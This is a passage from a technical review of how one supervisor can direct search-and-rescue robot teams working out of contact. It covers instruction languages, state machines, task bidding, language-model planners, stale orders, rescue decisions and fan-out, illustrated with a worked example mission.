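Al-Hussaini and colleagues propose a formal language for these instruction sets. It has seven tasks, each with arguments, which are the details the supervisor fills in.

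| Task | What the robot does | Typical arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Searches and maps a region | Region |
| Navigate | Drives to a place | Destination |
| Rescue | Tries to get a broken-down robot working again | Robot, place |
| Rendezvous | Meets another robot and swaps data | Robot, place, time window |
| Relay | Looks for another robot and gives it new orders | Robot, region, new orders |
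| Return | Drives back into range of the supervisor | Beacon |
| Wait | Stays where it is | Place, end time |

A rescue can succeed, fail, or leave the rescuing robot broken down too. A relay task deletes the other robot's old orders before installing the new ones.

The conditions that link these tasks use the robot's own records. Each robot stores its position, its current and past states, a list of events it has observed or received reports of, and the latest position and state it has for every teammate. Ready-made functions use these records to compute values that a condition can test, such as the driving time between two regions, whether a region is risky, or how many robots in a given state are within a given distance.

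A robot given the order "rescue any broken-down robot within 20 metres that nobody has helped yet" first checks whether there is a broken-down robot within 20 metres. It then counts the rescue attempts on that robot in its list of events, and goes ahead only if the count is zero. The supervisor cannot name the broken-down robot in advance, so that argument stays blank until the rescuer finds one.

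A robot's records can be as out of date as the supervisor's. If R2 helped R1 ten minutes ago and R3 has met neither of them since, the count on R3's list is still zero, so R3 will try to help R1 again.

### From a sentence to a state machine

Al-Hussaini and colleagues rewrite an English order as pseudocode, which is program text for human readers, and then turn the pseudocode into a state machine. A state machine lists the states the robot can be in, one at a time, and the conditions that move it from one state to another.

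Here is a full order for R3 in the example mission, with invented places and times:

> Search the warehouses. Meet R1 at the fuel station at 10:30, swap data and come back to the beacon. If R1 has not arrived by 10:40, go back to the warehouses, search until 11:15 and then return to the beacon. If your battery drops to the charge you need to reach the beacon plus fifteen minutes' reserve, return at once.

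The fuel station is 300 metres from the warehouses and 900 metres from the beacon. The warehouses are 750 metres from the beacon. At half a metre per second, these drives take 10, 30 and 25 minutes. In pseudocode the order becomes:

```
navigate(warehouses)
while time + travel(here, fuel station) < 10:30 and warehouses unfinished:
    explore(warehouses)
rendezvous(R1, fuel station, 10:30 to 10:40)
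if R1 did not come:
    navigate(warehouses)
    while time < 11:15 and warehouses unfinished:
        explore(warehouses)
return(beacon)
wait(beacon)

at any point before the return:
    if driving time left in battery <= travel(here, beacon) + 15 min:
        return(beacon)
```

Pseudocode forces the supervisor to spell out details that the English leaves open. "Meet R1 at 10:30" does not settle when R3 should stop searching, but the second line does: ten minutes before the meeting, or sooner if it has finished. The state machine then looks like this:

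| State | R3 leaves it when | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the warehouses | It arrives | First search |
| First search | It must leave to be on time, or has finished | Driving to the fuel station |
| Driving to the fuel station | It arrives | Waiting for R1 |
| Waiting for R1 | R1 comes | Swapping data |
| Waiting for R1 | It is 10:40 and R1 has not come | Driving back to the warehouses |
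| Swapping data | Both have everything | Returning |
| Driving back to the warehouses | It arrives | Second search |
| Second search | It is 11:15, or it has finished | Returning |
| Returning | It reaches the beacon | Waiting for orders |
| Any state before the return | The battery reaches its limit | Returning |

The rendezvous has three states (driving there, waiting and swapping data), all with the same partner, place and time window. The two warehouse searches are separate states because R3 leaves them under different conditions. The battery rule is an addition, since the functions that Al-Hussaini and colleagues list do not cover the battery. It follows the example of Team CSIRO Data61's robots, which return by themselves when their charge is low, according to Robinson and colleagues.

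### One order, three outcomes

If all goes well, R3 sets out from the beacon at 9:00, reaches the warehouses at 9:25 and searches for 55 minutes. It meets R1 at 10:30, spends two minutes swapping data and reaches the beacon at 11:02. The supervisor then gets R3's findings and R1's, which are half an hour old, and R1 can keep searching.

In the example mission, however, R1 has tipped over. R3 still leaves the warehouses at 10:20, waits at the fuel station until 10:40 and is back at 10:50. It searches for another 25 minutes and reaches the beacon at 11:40. R3 loses thirty minutes of searching because of the missed meeting. The supervisor heard about R1 at 10:00, before R3 left, but had no way to tell R3.

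In the last outcome, R1 is fine but rubble drains R3's battery faster than planned. At 10:10 R3 has 40 minutes of driving left, just enough for the 25-minute drive to the beacon plus the reserve. It abandons the search and the meeting and reaches the beacon at 10:35. R1 is left waiting at the fuel station, so its order also needs a branch for a missed meeting.

An order may also need a rule about unsent findings. In a preliminary run of the SubT final, one of Team CoSTAR's walking robots lost contact after 600 seconds and fell 80 seconds later with 22 object reports still unsent, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025). A limit on time out of contact would have turned the robot back before it fell only if the limit was shorter than 80 seconds. A rule to go back after, say, five unsent reports might have saved some of them, but it would also interrupt robots most often where they find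 the most.

### Faults in instruction sets

The most common fault is probably a missing branch. Suppose the supervisor leaves out the sentence about R1 being late. After the time window closes at 10:40, no condition ends R3's wait, so it stays at the fuel station until the battery rule applies. That happens at 11:15 if R3 started with three hours of charge and uses as much power standing as driving, or later if it uses less power standing.

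The full order also has gaps. For example, it does not cover a blocked road to the fuel station. A catch-all rule, such as returning whenever no other condition applies, deals with many gaps at once.

Other orders contain a task that the robot can never reach. Al-Hussaini and colleagues describe a robot ordered to explore two areas in turn and rescue any broken-down robot it finds there. If a certain event happens, it must move on to a third area and then a fourth, and from there nothing in its order sends it back to the first two. If a teammate then breaks down in the second area, the supervisor may expect a rescue because the order includes one, but the robot will not return.

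Sometimes a robot cannot reach a task in time. If R1 finishes its previous job at 10:10, a thousand metres from the fuel station, the drive takes 33 minutes and R1 arrives three minutes after R3 has left.

Two robots can also wait for each other. Suppose R2 has orders to wait at the school until R4 brings pictures of the bridge, and R4 has orders to wait at the bridge until R2 brings a map of the streets beyond it. Each order makes sense alone, so the supervisor will see the fault only by reading the two together. A time limit on every wait, like the time window of a rendezvous, lets the robots move again, although neither gets what it was waiting for.

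A carelessly written condition can waste a robot's time. For example, if an order leaves out the phrase "that nobody has helped yet", a robot may try the same failed rescue over and over. Software can find some of these faults before they do harm.

The way a robot stores its orders matters too. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that members of another SubT team built after the competition. It uses behaviour trees, in which the robot repeatedly runs through a branching set of checks and actions from the top. The battery rule therefore appears only once, near the top, whereas a state machine needs an exit for it from every state.

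In this system, the robot also rejects a request whose conditions do not hold, and the supervisor's screen offers only actions that are currently valid. These checks catch mistakes while the robot is in contact, but they do not stop an order that makes sense at 9:00 and no longer does at 10:30.

### Priority areas and bids

Under directed autonomy, robots work without a sequence of tasks written by the supervisor. *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*, by Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, explains how this worked for Team CSIRO Data61 in the SubT final. The robots created most tasks themselves, either to explore the edge of known ground or to bring data back to the base station. The supervisor could add tasks that sent a robot to a place or had it drop a radio module.

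Each robot calculates a bid for each task from the effort it requires, a reward that shrinks with time, and the robot's record of failures. It broadcasts its bids to every robot in range. The robots all apply the same rule to the same bids, so they agree on the winner without a central auctioneer. Each robot keeps an ordered list of the tasks it has won.

The supervisor steers the bidding mainly through priority levels. A task with a higher priority always comes first, whatever the rewards. If R3 has an ordinary-priority task 50 metres away and a high-priority task 700 metres away, it goes to the high-priority task first. This saves the supervisor from estimating rewards during a mission.

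The supervisor can change many priorities at once by marking a region on the map to draw robots in or keep them out. If the supervisor also prioritizes the paths through the region, every task further along those paths changes priority too. In a tunnel, this keeps drawing robots deeper as they discover more of it.

The supervisor also sets how long a robot may work out of contact and a time by which all robots must return. When either limit is reached, the robot creates a task to bring its data back.

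Robots keep bidding on tasks when the team splits up. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that single robots and small groups were cut off for up to ten minutes at the 2020 urban event. Robots in separate groups may then take on the same task. For example, R3 might win a side street with a bid of 80 in one group while R4 wins it with a bid of 60 in another. R4 drops the task when they come back into range, but any effort spent covering the same ground twice is wasted. Any robot can finish an exploration task that another has abandoned, as long as it has received the other's data.

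Sriganesh and colleagues report that Team CSIRO Data61 found the rewards hard to tune and had to adjust them for different environments. Chen, O'Brien and colleagues report that the supervisor sometimes drew regions that were too small, so robots chose tasks nobody had intended, and that the screen did not show why a robot had picked one task over another.

To write instruction sets, the supervisor must think ahead and spend time on each robot before it departs. The supervisor can then work out fairly well what an unseen robot is doing. For example, R3 should be on its way to the fuel station at 10:25 unless its battery has run low. Marking priority areas is much quicker, and the supervisor only has to judge which areas matter. But a robot that picks its own tasks could be in any of the areas it was last told to prioritise.

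The two approaches also cope differently with surprises. If the road to the warehouses has collapsed, R3's written order doesn't cover the situation, while a bidding R3 would move on to the next task on its list. If R1 tips over, bidding robots don't lose time waiting for it at a fuel station, because they have no appointments. But none of them plans to meet R1, and Team CSIRO Data61's system has no rescue task, so no robot looks for R1 until the supervisor sends one. Neither approach helps when the supervisor's own plans change while R3 is out of contact.

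A supervisor can mix the two. Team CSIRO Data61's interface also has a mode for sending one robot a fixed list of commands. In MoRoCo, the system built around a ring of meetings, Tian and colleagues represent each robot's plan as a timed sequence of drives and meetings. Nobody can predict all the later meetings and requests, so the software extends the plan as the mission goes on, and an order has to last only until the next meeting.

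### Orders in plain speech

In 2019 Al-Hussaini and colleagues left the automatic translation of English orders for future work. Language models can now do much of this translation, but most of the published tests assume that the robots stay in contact.

One way to limit mistakes is to give the model a fixed list of permitted actions and have other software reject anything else. Majeed and Majid (2026) do this in *CommandSwarm*, where a model turns speech or text commands into behaviour trees. They trained a small model on 2,063 made-up examples and tested it on 50 others. The checking software accepted 72% of its plans when the prompt contained no examples and 98% when it contained two. Without the extra training, the figures were 0% and 94%.

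A plan in the right format can still be wrong. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026), language models commanded twenty simulated robots. In one session the supervisor asked for a column, and the model's plan passed the format check but lined the robots up side by side. In 3 of 13 runs with a language model, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a load that another was already collecting.

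Reports from the robots can mislead as well. In another run, one part of the software reported that all robots had arrived, although one the supervisor had requested was still at its starting point. A revised plan had dropped that robot, and the software checked only the remaining ones. Someone watching a screen could see that the robot hadn't moved, but a supervisor whose robots are out of contact has only the report to go by.

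The plan format in that system also has no conditions on time or events. A plan consists of steps in sequence or in parallel, and a sequence stops at the first failure. The format could not express what R3 should do if R1 fails to turn up by 10:40. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the language of Al-Hussaini and colleagues because its model also generates triggers and conditions for ending a mission. It was tested on only nine missions, each run five times.

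Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, test a setting closer to disaster response. In their simulation, fire spreads through a 2.5 by 2.5 kilometre town while groups of people move about the streets. A language model sets the tasks, and ordinary software checks that every place in the plan exists and that no tasks have circular dependencies. The robot team brought 98% of the people to safety, compared with 89% for the best earlier method.

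Part of the gain came from showing the model how old its information was. In one run the oldest observation was more than five and a half hours old, so the model sent all three drones to look again, and the team found the last group of people. When the model was not shown the ages, it treated the map as complete, and the team never found that group. But all the robots updated one shared map throughout, so the model never had to plan for a robot it could not reach. Mendoza and colleagues leave damaged networks, short-range radio and changes made by a human during the mission to future work.

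*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes field trials in which a ground robot received orders such as "I heard of activity near the red houses. Go check." The planning model ran on a distant server, so the team had to set up extra radios to keep the robot connected to it. On one of three attempts at that order, the robot lost contact and failed the mission. It already had its order, but it could not work out the next step without querying the model. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) reports this as one of two failures in fourteen missions and recommends that a robot be able to drive back into range by itself.

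A robot that carries its own model does not have this problem. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained on plans written by the much larger GPT-4o. On mapping and exploration tasks, the small model succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o and 13.5% for the small model without this training. It did worst when the request was vague and the robot had to explore unknown ground, which is the usual situation after an earthquake. There it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and newer small models would probably do better.

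*Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) condenses the team's command into one tiny neural network that each robot runs on board, so the robots can coordinate without a central computer.

An on-board model could handle a blocked road that the supervisor didn't anticipate, so the supervisor would have fewer branches to write in advance. But the robot would be harder to follow from the base station. With a written order, the supervisor can look up in the table where R3 should be at 10:25, whereas a model that replans may have sent it somewhere else.

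## Changing orders and rescuing robots beyond reach

At 10:00 in the example mission, the supervisor knows that R1 has tipped over and that R2 has photographed two spots at the school where someone may be lying. R3 does not have this information. The supervisor now wants R3 to help at the school, but R3's written order is to leave the warehouses at 10:20, wait for R1 at the fuel station until 10:40, and then go back to searching warehouses.

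### Getting word to R3

The least disruptive option is to wait until R3 reaches the beacon at 11:40 and give it new orders there, because no other robot has to leave its search.

A planned rendezvous can take just as little extra effort. If R3 were due to meet a robot that had just been in contact, that robot could hand over the new orders. Robots routinely pass on orders this way in the ring of meetings designed by Tian and colleagues. This works only if the partner has been in range at some point after the supervisor's plans changed, but R3's partner is R1.

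That leaves a relay task, with R2 as the messenger. Al-Hussaini and colleagues see such tasks as a way for an available robot to prevent problems for one already in the field. R2 is at the beacon and due to return to the school, 900 metres away. The supervisor needs five minutes to read its report and write the orders, so R2 can leave at 10:05.

If R2 heads for the warehouses, it arrives at 10:30 and misses R3, which left ten minutes earlier. The supervisor can foresee this from R3's written order and send R2 to the fuel station in R1's place, where it arrives at 10:35, five minutes before R3 would stop waiting. Suppose the school is 600 metres from the fuel station by road and 900 metres from the warehouses, and that handing over orders takes two minutes.

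| Method | R3 gets new orders | R2 reaches the school |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for R3 to return | 11:40 | 10:35 |
| R2 goes to the fuel station | 10:35 | 10:57 |
| R2 looks for R3 at the warehouses | About 10:50 | 11:22 |

Sending R2 to the fuel station takes 22 minutes from its search and redirects R3 more than an hour sooner. Sending R2 to the warehouses takes 47 minutes from its search, assuming it waits there until R3 comes back.

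Finding a robot takes much longer when it has no timetable. If the supervisor knows that R4 is somewhere in one area, and a messenger needs 20 minutes to sweep that area, the search takes 10 minutes on average. If R4 chooses its own tasks and is equally likely to be in any of three such areas, each ten minutes' drive from the next, the average rises to 40 minutes. R4 may also move during the search.

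The messenger may also fail. If one in ten breaks down on the way and one in five of the rest never finds its target, only 72% of orders arrive. The supervisor does not know which orders arrived, because the messenger is out of contact. Until R2 or R3 comes back, R3 could be following either its old order or the new one, and any plan for the other robots has to work in both cases.

A relay task also deletes the old orders. If R3 was due to meet R4 at eleven, R3 will no longer go, but R4 will still wait for it. The new order therefore has to repeat every commitment the supervisor wants R3 to keep.

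### Stale orders

A stale order is one that rests on old information and arrives later still, when the robot may know better. The age of an order when it reaches the robot is

age on arrival = time of arrival − time at which the information behind it was true

The supervisor last had news from R3 at 9:05, so an order that reaches R3 at 10:35 is based on information about R3's surroundings that is 90 minutes old. R2 came back after 55 minutes, the supervisor spent five minutes thinking and writing, and R2 then drove for 30 minutes. Reading reports faster would shorten only the supervisor's five minutes.

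An order goes stale on matters the robot can observe directly, but on everything else even an old message may be the best information the robot has. For example, the supervisor's news about the school is also more than an hour old by 10:35, since R2 took half an hour to drive back from there and arrived by 10:00, but R3 has not been there and has no newer information.

How often orders go stale depends on how fast things change. Suppose news that would change the supervisor's mind about the warehouses turns up at random, every four hours on average. The chance that some has turned up after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/4), or about 12% after 30 minutes and 31% after 90. Waiting for R3 to return is slow, but it is the only method that practically eliminates stale orders, because R3 delivers its own news before it gets the order.

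### An order to leave, and someone tapping

An order that is out of date when it arrives could lead to a death, as in this example. At 10:02 the owner of the warehouses tells the supervisor that nobody was at work when the earthquake struck. The supervisor writes an order for R3 to leave the warehouses, search the east wing of the school, and be back at the beacon by noon. At 10:15, R3's microphone picks up tapping under a collapsed roof. R3's instructions don't cover this, so it leaves at 10:20 for the fuel station with the recording on board. R2 arrives at 10:35 with the new order.

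The supervisor would not have sent that order after hearing the recording. But R3 cannot judge the order, because it does not have the pictures from the school and the tapping may be a loose pipe.

One way to settle conflicting orders is for robots to follow the newest one, which is in effect what a relay task does. The supervisor can then be fairly sure where R3 is, provided R2 got through. R3 drives to the school, and the recording reaches the beacon at noon, an hour and three quarters after the tapping.

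The rule also has to define "newest". If R4 arrives at 10:45 with an order that the supervisor wrote at 9:50, R3 must not let that order overwrite the one from 10:05 just because it arrived later. Every order has to carry the time the supervisor wrote it. It should also carry the time of the news it is based on, because a later order can rest on older facts.

The robot could also be allowed to refuse the order. R3 compares the order with its records, finds that its own information about the warehouses is newer, and goes back there. It reports at 11:40, as its old order required. Meanwhile, the supervisor believes that two robots are searching the school when only R2 is. *Toward Initiative-Decision Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) addresses the underlying problem of when a robot should take control from a person and when it should hand it back.

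False alarms are the main difficulty with refusal. If R3's detectors raise a false alarm every 20 minutes on average, the chance of at least one in the 90 minutes since 9:05 is 99%, and R3 would refuse nearly every order. If counting only sounds that a second sensor confirms cut false alarms to one every five hours, R3 would still refuse about one order in four because of a false alarm.

The supervisor can instead write conditions into the order. Al-Hussaini and colleagues' language already allows a robot to test its own list of events, so the order for R3 could read:

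> Leave the warehouses and search the east wing of the school. Be back at the beacon by noon. But if you have recorded signs of life at the warehouses since 9:05, bring the recording to the beacon at once.

R3 leaves the fuel station at 10:37 and reaches the beacon at 11:07. R2 continues to the school as planned. The supervisor hears the recording and has the pictures from the school before deciding.

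| Rule | What R3 does | Supervisor hears the tapping |
|---|---|---|
| Newest order wins | Searches the school | 12:00 |
| Robot may refuse | Returns to the warehouses | 11:40 |
| Order carries conditions | Drives to the beacon | 11:07 |

A robot with the right to refuse could also drive straight to the beacon, but only if someone had decided beforehand what it should do on finding signs of life, which amounts to a condition. False alarms trigger conditions too, but they do less damage because R3 loses only about an hour driving to the beacon and back out, and the supervisor finds out what happened.

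Conditions cover only the exceptions the supervisor thinks of, but there are usually few to think of because an order tends to have only one or two reasons behind it. The supervisor gave this order because the warehouses seemed empty, so the obvious exception is evidence that they were not. For situations the conditions don't cover, "newest order wins" seems the better fallback because it at least keeps R3 where the supervisor expects it. It seems worth letting robots refuse orders only in a few cases agreed before the mission, such as when a road no longer exists.

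### Commands that come too soon

A correct order can still do harm if it arrives while the robots are adjusting to the last one. The evidence comes from swarms, large groups of simple robots that coordinate by watching their neighbours. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field with 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together helped.

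People could stop the swarm, give it a heading, or switch on constraints that pushed robots apart when closer than 1.5 metres and drew them together when more than 3 metres apart. Each robot misread the heading by a random angle. Every two seconds it corrected itself by averaging its direction with its neighbours'.

This takes time. For example, say three robots in a row are off the ordered heading by +30, 0 and −60 degrees, and each sees only its immediate neighbors. After one round of averaging they are off by +15, −10 and −30 degrees, and after two by +2.5, −8.3 and −20. The gap between the outermost headings halves each round, from 90 degrees to 45 to 22.5. The robots eventually agree on a heading about 9 degrees off, which is usable. If a new command arrives at this point, each robot has a new error and the averaging starts again.

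Each person searched under three conditions: no delay, a 10-second delay in each direction, and the same delay with a display that predicted the robots' positions up to 20 seconds ahead. Connectivity in the table measures how cohesive the swarm is, and is zero if the swarm has split.

| Average per search | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
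| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, people had to wait 20 seconds to see what a command had done. They gave fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues named this effect in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), using "neglect benevolence" to mean that leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command can improve its performance. Neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, usually rests on the opposite assumption, that robots only get worse the longer a person ignores them.

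Early commands harmed the swarm's cohesion and heading but did not clearly reduce the number of targets found. People without a delay gave the most commands and had the loosest swarms, yet found the most targets. Those who often switched on the constraints kept the swarm together but steered it less accurately. Those who seldom did so got the swarm to agree on 74% of their headings but swept less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets. With the predictive display, the number of targets found did not differ significantly from the number found without delay, although 21 people are too few to show that the two are equal.

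The same research group later proved, in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014), that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, and gave a method for calculating the best moment for a command. They expected people to be poor at estimating that moment unaided. The group's *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to it, and do better when the display shows how far the robots have progressed towards agreement.

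The numbers don't carry over to four robots in a ruined district, which don't average their headings and whose delays run to an hour instead of ten seconds, but the same problem arises wherever orders take time to spread. If R2 takes a change of plan out to a ring of meetings, R3 may receive it at 10:40 and R4 at 10:55. If another robot leaves the beacon with a second change at 10:45, some of the team will be on the original plan and some on the first revision. For a while, robots may search the same streets or leave a gap between them. Unless the second change is urgent, the supervisor does better to hold it until the first has reached every robot.

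### Whether to rescue R1

R1 has been lying beside a wall since at least 9:40. In *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta regard robot failures as inevitable in such missions and expect working robots to attempt some rescues, even though the team may lose the rescuer too.

To put numbers on this, let each robot be worth 1, meaning all the searching it could do in the five hours left. A rescue succeeds with a probability of 0.5 and costs the team the rescuer with a probability of 0.15. In the remaining 35% of cases nothing changes. The trip takes an hour of the rescuer's time, or 0.2 of its value. The expected gain is

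0.5 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.15

so the rescue is worth sending. This holds only if R1 is still lying there in need of help. R4 may have come past and set it upright, or its battery may have run out. If there is a 40% chance of something like this, the trip succeeds only 30% of the time:

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05

Now the supervisor should not send a rescuer. The calculation assumes that the danger lies in the drive, so the rescuer runs the risk even if there is no robot to rescue. If all the danger lies in the rescue attempt, the rescuer is safe when it finds none, and the result is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.15) − 0.2 = 0.01. That is too close to zero to justify the trip when the figures are this rough.

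A 40% chance that R1's situation has changed is plausible. R2 took 20 minutes to reach the beacon after passing R1, so a rescuer that leaves at 10:05 reaches R1 at 10:25, 45 minutes after the sighting. If R1's situation changes once every 90 minutes on average, the chance that it has changed by then is 39%. If the danger is in the drive, the rescue breaks even at a 30% chance, which corresponds to arriving 32 minutes after the sighting. The drive takes 20 minutes, so the supervisor would have to send the rescuer within 12 minutes of the sighting, which is impossible here because R2's report took 20 minutes to arrive.

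At 9:40, R2 was already beside R1, so it would not have had to drive there, and there was no doubt about R1's condition. An earlier instruction for R2 to rescue R1 if necessary would have been much better than anything the supervisor can arrange at 10:05.

### Rescue policies

The same three researchers wrote two papers on the rescue decision, *Generation of Context-Dependent Policies for Robot Rescue Decision-Making in Multi-Robot Teams* (2018) and *A Policy Synthesis-Based Framework for Robot Rescue Decision-Making in Multi-Robot Exploration* (2018). A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to every situation a robot may face. Under a context-dependent policy, the same broken-down robot may be worth rescuing in one situation but not in another. A robot can carry the policy and, while out of contact, apply it to what it sees at the time.

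The invented figures show how the decision depends on the context. Each row changes one condition of the basic case, in which the supervisor sends a rescuer from the beacon and is sure the news is correct.

| Context | Calculation | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.2 | 0.15 | Rescue |
| News may be out of date (40%) | 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.2 | −0.05 | Leave |
| A robot is passing R1 anyway | 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.05 | 0.30 | Rescue |
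| Two hours left instead of five | 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.5 | −0.15 | Leave |
| R1 lies beneath an unstable wall | 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.2 | −0.05 | Leave |

The row for two hours shows everything relative to a robot's remaining value, and an hour's trip now uses up half of that value. Rescues therefore make most sense early in a mission, but unsent data can justify a later one. If R1 holds an hour of findings and its radio still works, a rescuer can copy them even if it fails to set R1 upright.

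A policy also needs a rule for when to stop trying. Suppose half of all breakdowns are easy, with a success rate of 0.8, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.2. The average is 0.5, as before. After one harmless failure, the chance that the breakdown is an easy one falls from 50% to about 7%, and the chance that a second attempt works falls to 24%. If the second attempt takes half an hour, which counts as 0.1, the gain is 0.24 − 0.15 − 0.1, which is slightly below zero. This supports the phrase "that nobody has helped yet" in the rescue order, which would otherwise look overcautious.

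In the model used by Al-Hussaini and colleagues, a revived robot resumes what it was doing before it broke down, even if its orders are now out of date. If the rescue takes 15 minutes, R1 resumes its search of the apartment blocks at 10:40 and then leaves for a meeting at the fuel station that was due at 10:30. The rescuer should therefore carry new orders for R1. The detour may also make the rescuer miss a rendezvous of its own, so its schedule needs checking too.

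### Planning to lose robots

The supervisor can also plan so that the team gets by without rescues. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) describes two ways to make a team resilient: choosing routes that limit the damage when a robot fails, and changing the other robots' routes afterwards to make up for the loss. In one standard version of the problem, the team earns a reward for each place a robot visits, and a robot has some chance of being destroyed on each stretch of road.

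Suppose R4 can visit a safe park on its own side of the river and a school annexe across a bridge. Each crossing destroys one robot in five, and each place is worth 1. Visiting the annexe first has an expected value of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, because R4 has to survive the bridge twice to reach the park. Visiting the park first has an expected value of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. But if R4 is out of contact, the park counts only if the findings get back. If R4 goes straight from the park to the bridge and is destroyed there, the supervisor gets nothing from either place. Visiting the park first is better only if R4 reports, or meets another robot, before it crosses.

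In *Contingency Handling in Mission Planning for Multi-Robot Teams*, Shriyam (2019) schedules tasks that may or may not become necessary, such as recovering from a robot failure, in advance. In simulations, this did better than either reacting once something had gone wrong or taking a conservative approach. In the example mission, it would mean giving R2 a route past the apartment blocks, with time to spare for a rescue, before anyone knows whether R1 will need one.

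Both approaches need estimates of how often robots fail, and the supervisor may not have good ones. *Heuristics-Based Multi-Agent Task Allocation for Resilient Operations* (Gregory, Al-Hussaini and Gupta, 2019) points out that many methods for assigning tasks rely on simplified models of robot failure, task failure and missing information. When R4 is an hour overdue, the supervisor has to divide up its work without knowing whether R4 has failed, and the robot may come back with the work already done.

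## Workload, attention and trust under time pressure

In the example mission, the supervisor took five minutes to read R2's report and write new orders. R2 was the only robot at the beacon, so no other robot had to wait. If R3 and R4 had come back at the same moment, they would have stood idle while the supervisor read, or left again with their old orders. The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how much attention each robot needs and when it needs it.

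### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on a robot each time they attend to it. Neglect time is how long the robot then works acceptably alone. Researchers usually measure it as the average time until the robot's expected performance falls below a threshold. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy and fan-out as one way to measure how much attention it demands.

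Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide a robot's activity time by its interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot makes progress after a command, and it can overlap with the interaction. A car moves nearly all the time its driver is steering, and hardly at all otherwise, so one person cannot drive two cars. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up and then runs for days. If a robot keeps working throughout the interaction, its activity time is its neglect time plus its interaction time, and the formula becomes

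fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can work alone for 12 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs three minutes of the supervisor's attention (its interaction time), one supervisor can manage five robots, a number called the fan-out. While one robot works alone, the supervisor can spend three minutes on each of the other four.

This assumes that the supervisor turns to each robot the moment it needs attention. In practice a robot may wait because the supervisor has not noticed its problem, or has noticed but is busy with another robot. A later version of the formula therefore adds waiting time:

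fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits three minutes, the estimate drops from five robots to three.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested both versions. Twelve people guided simulated robots through a maze to fetch objects in eight-minute sessions. They scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. The table gives the average times in seconds.

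| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 |

In teams of eight, each robot spent half its time waiting. People did best with four to six robots, which neither formula predicted. The first gave estimates from 2.45 to 4.32 robots, depending on the team size that supplied the measurements. With the times in the table, the corrected formula gives fewer than two robots at every team size, which is more consistent but much too low. Olsen and Wood use their version mainly to compare interfaces, which seems safer than using it to decide how many robots to deploy.

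Other estimates of fan-out also vary. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 studies of one person with several robots and found two that estimated fan-out at nine. They list only one study that varied the communication delay, and it used at most two robots.

### Work that arrives in bursts

With a working link, the supervisor can attend to any robot at any time, but robots working out of contact can get attention only when they return. If a robot can work acceptably alone for 12 minutes but returns after 20, it may work poorly for eight minutes before anyone can step in. If it can work alone for 40 minutes, it returns 20 minutes before it needs attention.

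Suppose four robots each return every 20 minutes and each needs three minutes of attention. The supervisor is busy for 12 minutes in every 20, or 60% of the time. With 17 minutes away and three minutes of interaction, the first formula gives a fan-out of 6.7, so four robots look easy. But how long they wait depends on when they arrive:

| Returns in each 20 minutes | Average wait | Longest wait |
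|---|---|---|
| One every five minutes | None | None |
| Two pairs, ten minutes apart | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| All four together | 4.5 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the robots return at independent, random times, the average wait is just under a minute. However, 45% of returning robots find the supervisor busy, because the other three robots' reports fill nine minutes of every 20. The chance that no robot has to wait in a given 20 minutes is (1 − 12/20)³, or about 6%. With six robots, which the formula still allows, the supervisor is busy 90% of the time and three out of four returning robots have to wait.

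However, robots often don't return at random times. Robots with the same deadline in their instruction sets come back together, and so do robots that were waiting for the same blocked road to clear. In the ring of meetings designed by Tian and colleagues, one robot brings everyone's data, so the supervisor gets 12 minutes of reading at once and opens the last report nine minutes after it arrives. The robot either waits for the full set of orders or leaves with orders that don't take the last report into account.

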